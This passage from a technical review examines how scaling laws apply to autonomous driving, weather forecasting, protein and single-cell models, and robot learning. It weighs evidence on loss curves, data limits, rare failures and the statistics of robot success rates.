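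At any given compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Driving models therefore need a lot of data for their size, even though the best size grows quickly with compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because most driving is uneventful. Luo's team had similarly pointed to repetition in code.

The curve also flattened towards the largest budgets, and a formula with a floor fitted much better than one without. The floor could reflect real uncertainty about what other drivers will do, but it could also come from the dataset. The training examples start only 1.5 seconds apart and last 16 seconds, so neighbouring examples share nine-tenths of their content. The 541 million examples therefore contain far less variety than the same number of separate recordings would. The simplified scene also leaves out details, such as a pedestrian's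 gaze, that might make the future easier to predict.

The team also trained some models only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested them on the movements of the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of these observations helped as much as two to three miles of the Waymo cars' own driving. A car passes many other vehicles on every trip, so it collects such observations at almost no extra cost. The observations all came from Waymo's own sensors, though, and footage from other vehicles might be less useful.

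### From prediction to simulated driving

A model that predicts recorded traffic well may still drive badly, because its small mistakes can lead it into situations that no careful driver would have recorded. To test this, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained each model to follow a route and put it in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the surrounding traffic moved as recorded, and models that imitate human drivers controlled the rest. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

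The number of failures fell as pretraining compute increased, again roughly as a power law with a floor, though the team warns that its compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a law for failures. Earlier studies had often found that accuracy on recorded traffic was a poor predictor of performance in simulated driving, but they compared models with different designs, whereas Waymo's study varied only the scale. Loss was likewise most informative about language models' skills when the other design and training choices stayed fixed.

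The score partly measures resemblance to people, because a car that waits much longer than the human did fails the test even if waiting was safer. Any test built from logs also has a more basic problem, which is that a log only records how a cyclist, for example, reacted to what the safety driver did. If the model brakes a second later than the driver did, the cyclist's reaction in the simulator is a guess.

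Simulation results also depend on the set-up. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained academic models to imitate recorded driving and tested them on unseen scenes in a different simulator. Errors followed a curved power law and had nearly reached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's study used nearly 60 million clips, so this plateau is weak evidence that driving data in general stop being useful after 20,000 scenes.

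### The record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%. This works out to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

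Waymo has an interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found something similar. Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few miles to judge by. The researchers could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

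The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS comparison. Robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. They also did not operate driverless on freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's own comparison uses a human benchmark that covers only ordinary streets in cities with hardly any snow.

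On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The department called such incursions an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued after an earlier restriction and attempted fixes in May. In another incident, a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

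The crash record and the suspension are compatible, because a fleet can injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still mishandle a situation that most people would recognise at once. Neither confirms or refutes the scaling study, which examined only one component of the system. The road record depends on the whole vehicle and on where the company chooses to operate it.

### Why rare situations stay hard to forecast

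The average error can fall steadily while performance in a rare situation hardly improves. Suppose that a kind of situation makes up a share q of the data. The average loss is then

$$L = (1-q)\,L_{\text{common}} + q\,L_{\text{rare}}.$$

If the rare case makes up one in 100,000 examples and its loss is ten times the ordinary loss, it contributes about 0.01% of the total. Halving its loss would lower the average by 0.005%, which is far too little to see on a scaling curve, so a developer couldn't tell from the curve whether the cars were getting better at handling closed lanes.

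Training has the same difficulty. The logs in the scaling study cover 5.6 million miles, so a situation that arises once in a million miles would appear five or six times. Construction zones are much more common than that, and Baniodeh's team lists them among the scenes in its data, along with road closures and freeways. But closures differ in their cones, signs, lighting and vehicles, so a particular combination can still be rare.

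Road testing can detect rare failures only after a great many miles. If failures occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate that a clean record can rule out:

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if a type of accident had never happened in Waymo's 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles. Testing whether a software update had halved that rate would take several times more miles than Waymo has already driven, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

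The assumption of independence is also doubtful for a fleet, because cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. Three cars entering one closure may be one error of judgement repeated three times. An error on a new type of road could affect every car sent there, so a good record on city streets gives limited information about freeways.

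Developers can address the problem by choosing their data. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 4 million driving demonstrations sorted into 23 kinds of scenario and found that including more of the rare kinds led to large improvements. This works for situations that someone has thought to list, but a scaling curve doesn't reveal problems in the others.

### Why weather suits machine learning

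Weather forecasting avoids several of these difficulties. Models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical observations with a physical model. It describes the atmosphere for every hour since 1979, on a grid with cells a quarter of a degree wide. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) uses 71 quantities at each grid point, such as temperature and wind at different heights, or nearly 74 million numbers per snapshot.

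Weather data don't need human labels, because the snapshot recorded six hours later is the correct answer to the forecast. The data format and the laws of physics are the same everywhere. A forecast doesn't affect the weather, so old records can test a new model fairly. If a car brakes later than the recorded driver did, it changes what happens next, and the old record is no longer a fair test. In daily use, a forecaster learns within hours or days whether a prediction was right, and gets new answers every day.

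Subramanian's team trained models of 0.7 to 457 million parameters, with compute budgets from $6 \times 10^{16}$ to $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. They kept the learning rate constant until the last 5% of each run, then lowered it, so they could extend a run to the next budget by resuming from just before the reduction. Over this thousandfold range, the lowest loss at each budget followed a clean trend. The best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.58}$ and the number of training samples as $C^{0.43}$, close to the exponents for driving.

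The lower loss from more compute also reduced forecast errors at every horizon up to ten days. At the largest of these budgets, a model with 204 million parameters beat a leading physics-based forecast and matched GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. Training took about six hours on 32 graphics processors. The team estimates that GraphCast used roughly 17 times as much compute, over about four weeks.

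### Where the weather curve broke

Subramanian and colleagues then extended the trend to budgets 5 and 37.5 times larger and trained one model at each. Both models ended with a higher loss than the trend predicted. The smaller model had made about 6 passes through the data and the larger about 14. The gap between training and test errors suggested overfitting. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed that gap, but the loss stayed above the predicted value. The most likely explanation is that the models had no new weather data left to learn from.

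The weather scaling law fitted its runs well over a thousandfold range, but its prediction was wrong at five times the largest budget. At some budgets, the fitted runs had already made several passes over the data, so the good fit gave little indication that the law would fail at a larger one. The extrapolation to Chinchilla was fairly accurate over a much larger gap, but it involved mostly fresh text.

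Money can do little about the shortage of weather data. The training set holds about 333,000 hourly snapshots from 38 years, so each additional year adds only 2.6%. Waiting for the record to double would take until the middle of the century. Finer grids and more satellite measurements could supply new detail sooner, but they would add no new years, and an unusual winter would still appear only once. Weather data are thus uniform, cheap and easy to score, but still limited in supply.

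### Same data, different exponents

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, compared five existing designs on the same data, with the same measure of error. The comparison took more than 430,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a power law without a floor to the loss as each model processed more training data:

| Model | Type of network | Data exponent | Factor by which ten times the data divides the loss |
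|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Transformer | 0.51 | 3.2 |
| AIFS | Graph transformer | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Pangu | Transformer | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| GraphCast | Graph network | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| SFNO | Fourier-based network | 0.34 | 2.2 |

The exponents range from 0.34 to 0.51, although all five models were trained on data about the same atmosphere. This range is hard to explain with theories that derive the exponent from the data alone. These exponents can't be compared directly with the text exponents for loss above a floor.

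The two weather studies reach different conclusions about how to use more compute. Yu and colleagues recommend putting most of it into more training data, whereas Subramanian's team found that model size should grow somewhat faster than data. Yu's compute budgets were much smaller, and for several designs the team tested only sizes above the best one or only sizes below it. For Pangu, they found no clear relation between loss and compute. Subramanian's result is probably the better guide at larger budgets, until the data run out.

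### What an average weather error hides

The average loss combines quantities that improve at different rates. In Yu's tests, Aurora gave the best predictions of near-ground wind, while GraphCast was better at near-ground temperature, so a wind-farm operator and a frost-warning service could reasonably choose different models. Yu and colleagues conclude that the average loss is only a rough guide to a model's value.

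Averaging also affects extremes. Most of these models learn by minimising squared error, which favours vague forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the other will be calm. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and wrong about both towns otherwise, so its squared error averages 800 per town. A forecast of 20 metres per second for both towns always has half that error, 400 per town, but it never predicts a dangerous wind.

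Subramanian's experiments show the same effect on a global scale. Training a model on several consecutive forecast steps lowered its errors at longer horizons, but partly by blurring fine detail. Using a different loss function in the last phase of training kept the detail sharp and left the average error almost unchanged. Two models with nearly the same score can therefore depict a storm very differently. Forecasters who care about extremes have to test for them separately, but a few decades of records contain few examples of the worst storms in any one place.

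### Proteins: better prediction without a clear gain in use

Biology has large public datasets, but they often lack the answer researchers want. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters. A protein language model learns to predict these letters, much as other language models predict words. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that in several studies the models' prediction error, or loss, follows a power law very closely. It adds that the models still appear undertrained well past the point where a text model would have had enough training, and concludes that further scaling should help.

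Drug and enzyme designers, however, want to know how a mutation affects a protein. ProteinGym, a standard benchmark, compares models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins work. A model assigns a probability to each mutated protein, and its score is the rank correlation between the probabilities and the measurements. A score of 1 means the model ranked the proteins perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

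*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested AMPLIFY, a family of models trained on yearly snapshots of the public protein database UniRef100 from 2011 to 2024. It found no clear sign of a scaling law, either with the models alone or when it combined them with increasing numbers of laboratory measurements. If protein data behaved like text, each later snapshot should have improved the ProteinGym score by a predictable amount.

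The paper infers that the field has not yet reached data saturation, so more data might still help. However, the probability of a protein sequence depends on evolutionary history and on which organisms biologists have chosen to sequence, as well as on how well the protein works. With more data, a model could get better at predicting the first two without getting better at ranking mutations. We can't tell from the yearly snapshots whether more data would help, because the mix of proteins in the database changed along with its size.

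*ProtLingo* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for scaling. It tested protein models on ProteinGym and other benchmarks under the same conditions, and the larger conventional models generally scored highest. The paper's own model, which activates only part of its network at a time, came first on efficiency, defined as the ProteinGym correlation divided by the number of active parameters in billions. That measure strongly favours small models. For example, a model with 150 million active parameters and a correlation of 0.40 would have an efficiency of 2.7, while one with 650 million and a correlation of 0.50 would have only 0.8, even though the second is more useful to anyone able to run it.

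Together, these studies suggest that a larger model can help with mutations even where training on more sequences has no predictable effect. But the studies used different models and training methods, so the difference does not establish a general rule about size and data.

### Single cells: a disputed benefit from more data

A second large source of biological data is single-cell sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in an individual cell. Researchers train models to predict parts of these profiles, then use them to identify cell types or study disease. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports that the performance of one such model, Geneformer, improved as a power law in the number of parameters. The team assembled profiles of about 104 million human cells, up from about 30 million in 2021. They had earlier found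 that a larger and more varied collection consistently made the model more useful for prediction.

Other comparisons give less reason to collect more cells. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* observes that five well-known models used pretraining collections of similar size, and suggests that 20 to 30 million cells may be enough. This is weak evidence, because the developers may simply have had access to the same public data. Finding out whether more cells help requires training the same model design on collections of several sizes and testing every version on the same tasks.

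*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* tested the models without further training on a particular task. It scored whether they grouped cells by biological type and whether they mixed cells from different experimental batches. The second test matters because a cell's profile also depends on the laboratory, chemicals and machine used to measure it. A model can lower its loss by learning these technical differences, which are useless to a doctor. The models might do better after fine-tuning, so their zero-shot limitations don't show that pretraining is worthless.

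These tests share a weakness with driving logs because they rely on past experiments that people chose for other reasons. Some proteins are much easier to measure than others, and a benchmark contains only the ones that somebody measured. Test cells may also overlap with the pretraining data, which the zero-shot study checked for. Even a valid high score shows only that a model can rank variants already in a laboratory's records. If the model proposes a new protein, someone has to make it and measure what it does, which may take weeks.

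## Experiments in robot learning

Robotics researchers measure scaling in two ways. Many calculate a model's prediction error on recordings held back from training, which is quick and usually gives smooth curves. Others count how often the robot completes a task. The success rate is much closer to what a customer wants to know, but chance has a large effect on the result. Each point on the curve also takes hours of work, because a person has to reset the objects after each attempt.

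The experiments also differ in the kind of model they train. Behaviour cloning trains a policy, a model that chooses actions, to predict what a person did next in each recorded situation. A world model instead predicts what the cameras will show after a given action, and a planner can use those predictions to choose actions.

### Exponents that change with the set-up

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, fitted scaling laws to both kinds of model. They needed more data than robots could supply, so they mostly used 8.6 years of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game, with the controller inputs that went with each image. They then estimated how the best model size grows with compute:

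| What the model predicts | How it receives each image | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|
| The next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 |
| The next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 |
| The player's next action | 540 tokens | 0.32 |
| The player's next action | One list of numbers | 0.66 |

All four rows concern the same game, yet with 100 times the compute, a developer would make the model 4 times larger in the third case and 21 times larger in the fourth. (These exponents govern the split between model size and data, not how fast the loss falls.)

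Pearce and colleagues traced the low value in the third row to weak feedback. Each moment of play takes 556 tokens, but only 16 encode the player's action, so the model gets feedback on 3% of what it processes. The actions are also coarse, since a player who runs forward may be chasing someone or escaping. The team reproduced the effect with tiny models that predicted the next character in Shakespeare. When they gave feedback on only one character in 16 and reduced the possible answers to two, the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

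The estimate also depended on the method. The 0.66 in the last row comes from the best runs at each level of compute. Fitting a formula to all the runs gave 0.47, which would reverse the advice about whether model size or data should grow faster.

Within one set-up, however, the predictions were good. The team trained an 894-million-parameter version of the first model with ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the curves, and its loss, size and amount of data agreed well with the forecast. They also found smooth curves in 14 days of recordings from a real robot arm, and the exponent for model size again rose as they cut each image into more tokens.

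### A scaling law for a robot world model

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, studied robot data on a much larger scale. The team, mostly at Meta, combined 23 public datasets with 6,692 hours of motion from 12 kinds of robot. They trained world models of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a grid of features, and the world model predicts how those features, rather than the pixels, will change. During testing it predicts nine steps ahead, using its own earlier predictions as input. The error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and real features. The team measured it in unfamiliar scenes from DROID, the collection of teleoperated robot recordings, and in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens.

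The lowest error at each level of compute followed

$$L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C} + E.$$

In an ordinary power law the exponent is fixed, but here it changes with compute. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the reducible error is

$$\frac{d\ln(L-E)}{d\ln C} = \alpha - 2\gamma\ln C.$$

The fit for DROID gave α = 1.91, γ = 0.0231 and E = 0.218. The slope is therefore about −0.22 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and −0.43 at $10^{22}$, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the reducible error than the one before. The formula can't hold below about $10^{18}$ FLOPs, where it implies that error rises with compute, but the smallest run used $2 \times 10^{19}$.

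Zholus and colleagues fitted the constants on models of up to 2 billion parameters and predicted the errors of 33 saved versions of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The predictions were off by an average of 0.0006 for DROID and 0.0014 for RoboCasa, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for an ordinary power law with a floor. This is a good result, but the test was not fully independent, because the team chose the formula from four candidates by how well each predicted these same large models. The extrapolation was probably also short. One training step of the largest model takes 3.8 times as much compute as a step of the 2-billion-parameter model, whereas Chinchilla used 190 times as much compute as the runs behind its forecast.

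As with text, the floor is much less certain than the curve. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs, both formulas give an error of about 0.234 for DROID. The ordinary power law has a floor of 0.182, so the error could fall by another 0.052, but under the chosen formula it could fall by only 0.016. Another flexible formula gave nearly the same floor as the chosen one. The team concludes that its models are close to the limit of their data and recommends collecting more varied recordings instead of only enlarging the models.

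Part of the floor also came from the training method, since the fitted floor fell without any new recordings when the team changed only the last phase of training. In this second version, the models were trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and some of the images were sharper. Each training step took several times more compute, but above a total of somewhere between $5 \times 10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOPs, the second version had a lower error than the first for the same total compute.

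Scaling also depended on the encoder. The project began with V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained on video, but world models built on it often collapsed above a certain size, and adding data could make training unstable. With its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, the error fell predictably with scale. In published tests, the two encoders are about equally good at recognising actions and objects, and V-JEPA 2 scores higher on a test of intuitive physics (66.0% against 58.8%). V-JEPA 2.1 is far better at fine spatial detail, scoring 47.9 against 24.4 at outlining objects, with less than half the error in judging depth.

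The team suspects that spatial detail made the difference. This is plausible, since a planner needs the gripper's exact position, but it is still a guess, because the encoders also differ in size and training and nobody has varied these features one at a time. Researchers who had tried only the older encoder could reasonably have concluded that robot world models don't scale.

### From prediction to planning

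To plan with the model, the robot receives a picture of the finished task. The planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, concentrates its search around the promising ones, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. Then it looks again and replans. In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared at different amounts of training compute:

| Task | Compute at which the ability appeared |
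|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given position | About $10^{20}$ FLOPs |
| Do the same while holding an object | About $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs |
| Reach around an obstacle | About $10^{21}$ FLOPs |
| Push an object towards a target | About $10^{22}$ FLOPs |

No model succeeded at pushing below about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and all of them began to succeed above it. This looks like the sudden jumps in language models, and the scoring may again be partly responsible, because a trial counted as a success only if the object ended up closer to its target. But that standard is lenient, so the smaller models' failures were not near misses. A forecaster who saw only the smaller models' steadily falling error could not have predicted when pushing would start to work.

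The obstacle task shows that lower error alone does not always produce better results. With the original training, results improved only loosely with compute, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. A clear trend appeared only after the models were trained to predict ten steps ahead. To get around an obstacle, the arm must first move away from its goal, and a planner can't identify this detour as useful unless its predictions are reliable several steps ahead.

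Success also rose with model size on a real robot arm. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, the success rate increased from 60% to 67% for grasping, from 30% to 50% for lifting, and from 21% to 27% for picking an object up and placing it elsewhere. But average progress on pick-and-place fell from 49% to 42%. π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions, succeeded at pick-and-place 53% of the time but never at lifting. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5's training data rarely used the word "lift". They warn against comparing the two systems directly, since each received its goals in a different form.

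### More hours or larger models

Companies hold the largest collections of robot training data and have produced the scaling results based on them. Generalist reported in 2025 that its models with about a billion parameters stopped improving partway through pretraining on the 270,000 hours of recordings used for GEN-0, while those with 7 billion or more continued to improve. The company also found that, after some further training on each new task, error on those tasks fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data.

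Xiaomi found a weaker effect of model size than Generalist did. Its three models, with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters, improved with size, but less than they did with more data. The two results may well be compatible, since even Xiaomi's smallest model was larger than the Generalist models that stalled. Neither company varied model size and data together over a full grid, so there is no formula like Chinchilla's for working out the best balance between them.

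Xiaomi trained its model on 100,000 hours of data but measured its scaling curves on only about 20,000, because of limited compute. Models trained on an eighth or a quarter of those 20,000 hours began to overfit, and their error on new recordings fell and then rose. With half or all of the 20,000 hours, the error was still falling when training ended. The curves support the claim that more data helped up to about 20,000 hours, but they don't show how much the other 80,000 contributed.

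NVIDIA's EgoScale study (2026) pretrained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, with estimates of their hand movements, instead of recordings from handheld grippers. Each doubling of the data lowered the prediction error by about the same amount, and lower error went with better performance on a real robot hand. This is encouraging for efforts to replace teleoperation with cheap video. But the error can't keep falling by equal amounts indefinitely, because it would eventually become negative.

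A robot model can have a smooth error curve and still perform poorly. Xiaomi reports that its model succeeded 13.93% of the time on RoboDojo, a difficult set of simulated tasks. That was the best result at the time, up from 8.80%. The same model succeeded 57.4% of the time on RoboCasa365 and 74.5% on the original RoboCasa.

Other systems score close to 100% on some of the easier benchmarks. *Teach and Grow* used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to direct a robot through software tools, with a few demonstrations per task and no further training. The system succeeded 99.9% of the time on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, and 92.4% of the time on a version with altered conditions. The paper also proposes a scaling law in which errors on future tasks fall as the robot accumulates reusable experience, but nobody has measured whether they do.

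### When a robot's own errors change what it sees

Like a self-driving car, a robot can drift into situations that its recordings don't cover, because each small mistake changes what it sees next. Suppose the policy adds a new error δ at each step, and that an existing error grows or shrinks by a factor g:

$$e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + \delta.$$

Suppose that at each step a robot policy's existing error is multiplied by g and a new error of δ = 0.1 mm is added. With g = 0.9, the policy corrects most of its drift and is about 1 mm off after 30 steps. With g = 1.1, it is 16 mm off, enough to miss a cup handle. The two policies could still have the same error on held-out recordings, because each prediction there starts from a situation that a person reached, so the test mostly measures δ. Skilled operators make few large mistakes, so their recordings may contain little information about how to recover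 from one.

Average prediction error also gives every moment the same weight. If a gripper opens half a second too early, only a few frames in a long recording are wrong, but the robot drops the object. A good decision can also count as an error. If a person moved around a cup on the left and the policy would go around it on the right, the recorded and predicted actions differ greatly, although both avoid the cup.

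In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that squared error on held-out actions often did not reflect how well their robots performed, so they scored physical trials instead. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in simulation.

The best evidence that lower loss predicts better performance comes from games. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments in which agents learned to imitate a skilled player in Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game. In every game, agents with lower loss scored higher, with a correlation stronger than −0.94. They argue that weak correlations elsewhere come from training repeatedly on small datasets, where overfitting distorts the loss. Their own world models showed a correlation of about 0.8 between loss and the quality of the generated video.

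Both findings are credible. The game experiments compared models of one design that imitated a consistent expert, and simulators can run thousands of games under the same conditions. Loss predicts language models' benchmark scores in the same circumstances. The RoboJEPA results show that the type of error also matters. A test that makes a model continue from its own predictions for nine steps reveals part of its drift, which a one-step test can't do. The planner still has to use those predictions well, which no offline test fully covers.

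### New places and objects

Lin and colleagues ran some of the most careful experiments to date on what kind of data a robot needs. They recorded people using handheld grippers to pour water and place a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 locations with a different object in each. They then trained policies on subsets that varied the number of locations, objects and demonstrations. Across the whole project, they collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 physical trials. Testers scored each step of a task from 0 to 3, with the policies tested in random order.

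The gap between the average score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of locations, objects, or location-object pairs. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. New places were harder than new objects. For both tasks, eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8 on new objects in the same room.

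The team used this result to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places in one afternoon. In eight new places with new objects, the resulting policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time. This is a useful success for a scaling study because the rule led to a good data collection plan for tasks that weren't used to derive it.

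The numerical law is less certain than the practical rule. Each curve has only six points, too few for the team to estimate a floor, meaning a shortfall from a perfect score that more data cannot remove, so they left it out. For the mouse task, the fit predicts a score of 0.99 after training on 1,191 pairs of places and objects, 37 times as many as the study used. If gripper or camera failures kept the score even 2% below perfect, no number of places would be enough to reach 0.99. Lin and colleagues left the prediction for others to test.

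The experiments also covered only one task at a time, and the policies depended heavily on earlier training with images. Fine-tuning all of a pretrained visual network gave a score of 0.90 for pouring water, while training the same network from scratch gave 0.03. Enlarging the visual network raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90, but enlarging the part that generates movements did not help. The 1,600 demonstrations per task therefore supplemented a very large amount of image data.

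### How much pretraining saves

A general-purpose robot would have to learn many tasks, so it matters whether learning earlier tasks makes later ones easier to learn. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of data. They then trained these policies further on individual tasks and compared them with policies of the same design trained only on the task being tested.

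This is also company research, but the team took unusual care to avoid bias. In the physical trials, the operator didn't know which policy was controlling the robot, and the trials ran in random order. An overlay on the camera image helped the operator return every object to the same starting position. The team ran 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each policy on each task, and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

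Pretraining reduced the task-specific data needed by a factor of three to five in difficult conditions. Across five long simulated tasks, the pretrained policy needed less than 30% of the data to match the policy trained from scratch. On a physical task, setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them. Its advantage also tended to grow when conditions changed. On 16 familiar simulated tasks, the pretrained policy was clearly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under altered ones.

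The team compared policies pretrained on a quarter, half or all of its own tasks, and on all of them plus public data. When only 15% of the task-specific data was available, each addition to the pretraining data clearly improved performance. The team measured performance by the share of steps completed, because the robots finished these tasks too rarely for success rates to show differences between the policies.

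Some results were less favourable. Without further training on the task, the pretrained model was no better overall than single-task policies, and on some physical tests it was worse. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, further training made performance worse, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. The team also discovered after the trials that it had scaled the pretraining data incorrectly. Pretraining therefore seems useful for making the next task easier to learn, but these models could not simply take on new tasks.

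### How few trials lie behind a success rate

Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 of 50 trials. The observed rate p is 60%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{50}} = 0.60 \pm 0.14.$$

If a robot policy succeeds in 30 of 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Barreiros and colleagues calculate that 50 trials usually leave an interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. A laboratory needs about 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

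Many studies run far fewer trials. Xiaomi trained its model on four new physical tasks and compared it with π0.5. All 16 success rates in its table are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each comes from ten trials. With four times as much data, the Xiaomi model's success rate at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60%. If each rate does come from ten trials, that is a difference of one trial. For 7 successes in 10, the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 40% to 89%.

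Combining the four tasks makes the comparison more precise. If each task had ten trials, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of 40 with the smaller amount of data, and π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40. The difference of 35 points has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so it is too large to be mere luck. However, Xiaomi ran the comparison itself and doesn't describe it as blind. The increase from 75% to 85% with more data has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could easily be luck.

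Trials with the same bottle in the same kitchen are not independent, just as recordings from one scene are not, so the usual formula can give an interval that is too narrow. In the water-pouring task, success rates across the eight new places averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. More trials in those eight places would reveal little about how well the robot would do in a ninth. The interval also applies to only one trained policy, and training the same design again from another random start might give a different result.

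Independent tests would reduce the remaining doubts about company results. Xiaomi has published its code and model, and Meta's team has released every RoboJEPA model, so other laboratories can repeat their trials. No one appears to have published an independent test of Generalist's GEN-1, so its success rates remain company claims.

### Why precision can cost so much data

In factories, accuracy matters more than variety. Xu and colleagues studied how many demonstrations a simulated robot needs as a task requires more accuracy. In their main experiment, the robot put a square peg into a hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 mm. For a fixed clearance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. At 10 mm the exponent was 0.72, so halving the failure rate took 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 mm the exponent was only 0.19, and halving the failure rate took 38 times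 as many.

They then worked out how many demonstrations, N, the robot would need to reach a chosen success rate at each clearance, P. The results followed

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n.$$

The constant c is the limit of the system, here 2.35 mm. The constant n sets the number of demonstrations needed for a very loose fit, and m sets how quickly that number rises as the fit gets tighter. As P approaches c, the denominator approaches zero, so N grows without bound. Each time the margin P − c halves, the first term doubles, which squares the factor it contributes to N. A factor of 13, for example, becomes 169. Under an ordinary power law, each halving would multiply N by the same factor.

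The published constants match the rest of the paper if the logarithm is to base 2. They then give these requirements:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |
| 3 mm | 1.9 million | 3 quadrillion |

The lower rows are not realistic estimates. The team trained on sets of roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, extrapolated the larger requirements from the fitted lines, and never tested a 3 mm clearance. A formula with three adjustable constants will also usually fit five clearances closely, although the team made the test harder by using the same c for three success rates. Each point came from one training run, scored by the average of its three best results. An ordinary power law with a very small exponent might fit the same data fairly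 well.

The more dependable finding is that the limit changes when engineers improve the system. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. Replacing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations included pauses at the hole to correct the peg's alignment, which made it hard for the policy to predict the next action from the image. In the new ones, the peg went in with one direct movement. That method failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the team kept only the successes. Reducing the variation in starting conditions lowered c to 1.00 mm.

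If the law holds, no amount of data would be enough for the robot without a wrist camera at a 3 mm clearance, but cleaner demonstrations would leave it a comfortable margin. This fits the RoboJEPA result, where improving the encoder helped more than adding recordings. Model size can also be an obstacle. In a third task, rolling a ball to a distant target, extra data made no consistent difference until the team used a larger network. All of this happened in simulation, and real friction and sensor noise would probably change the values of c.

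### What 327 papers can establish together

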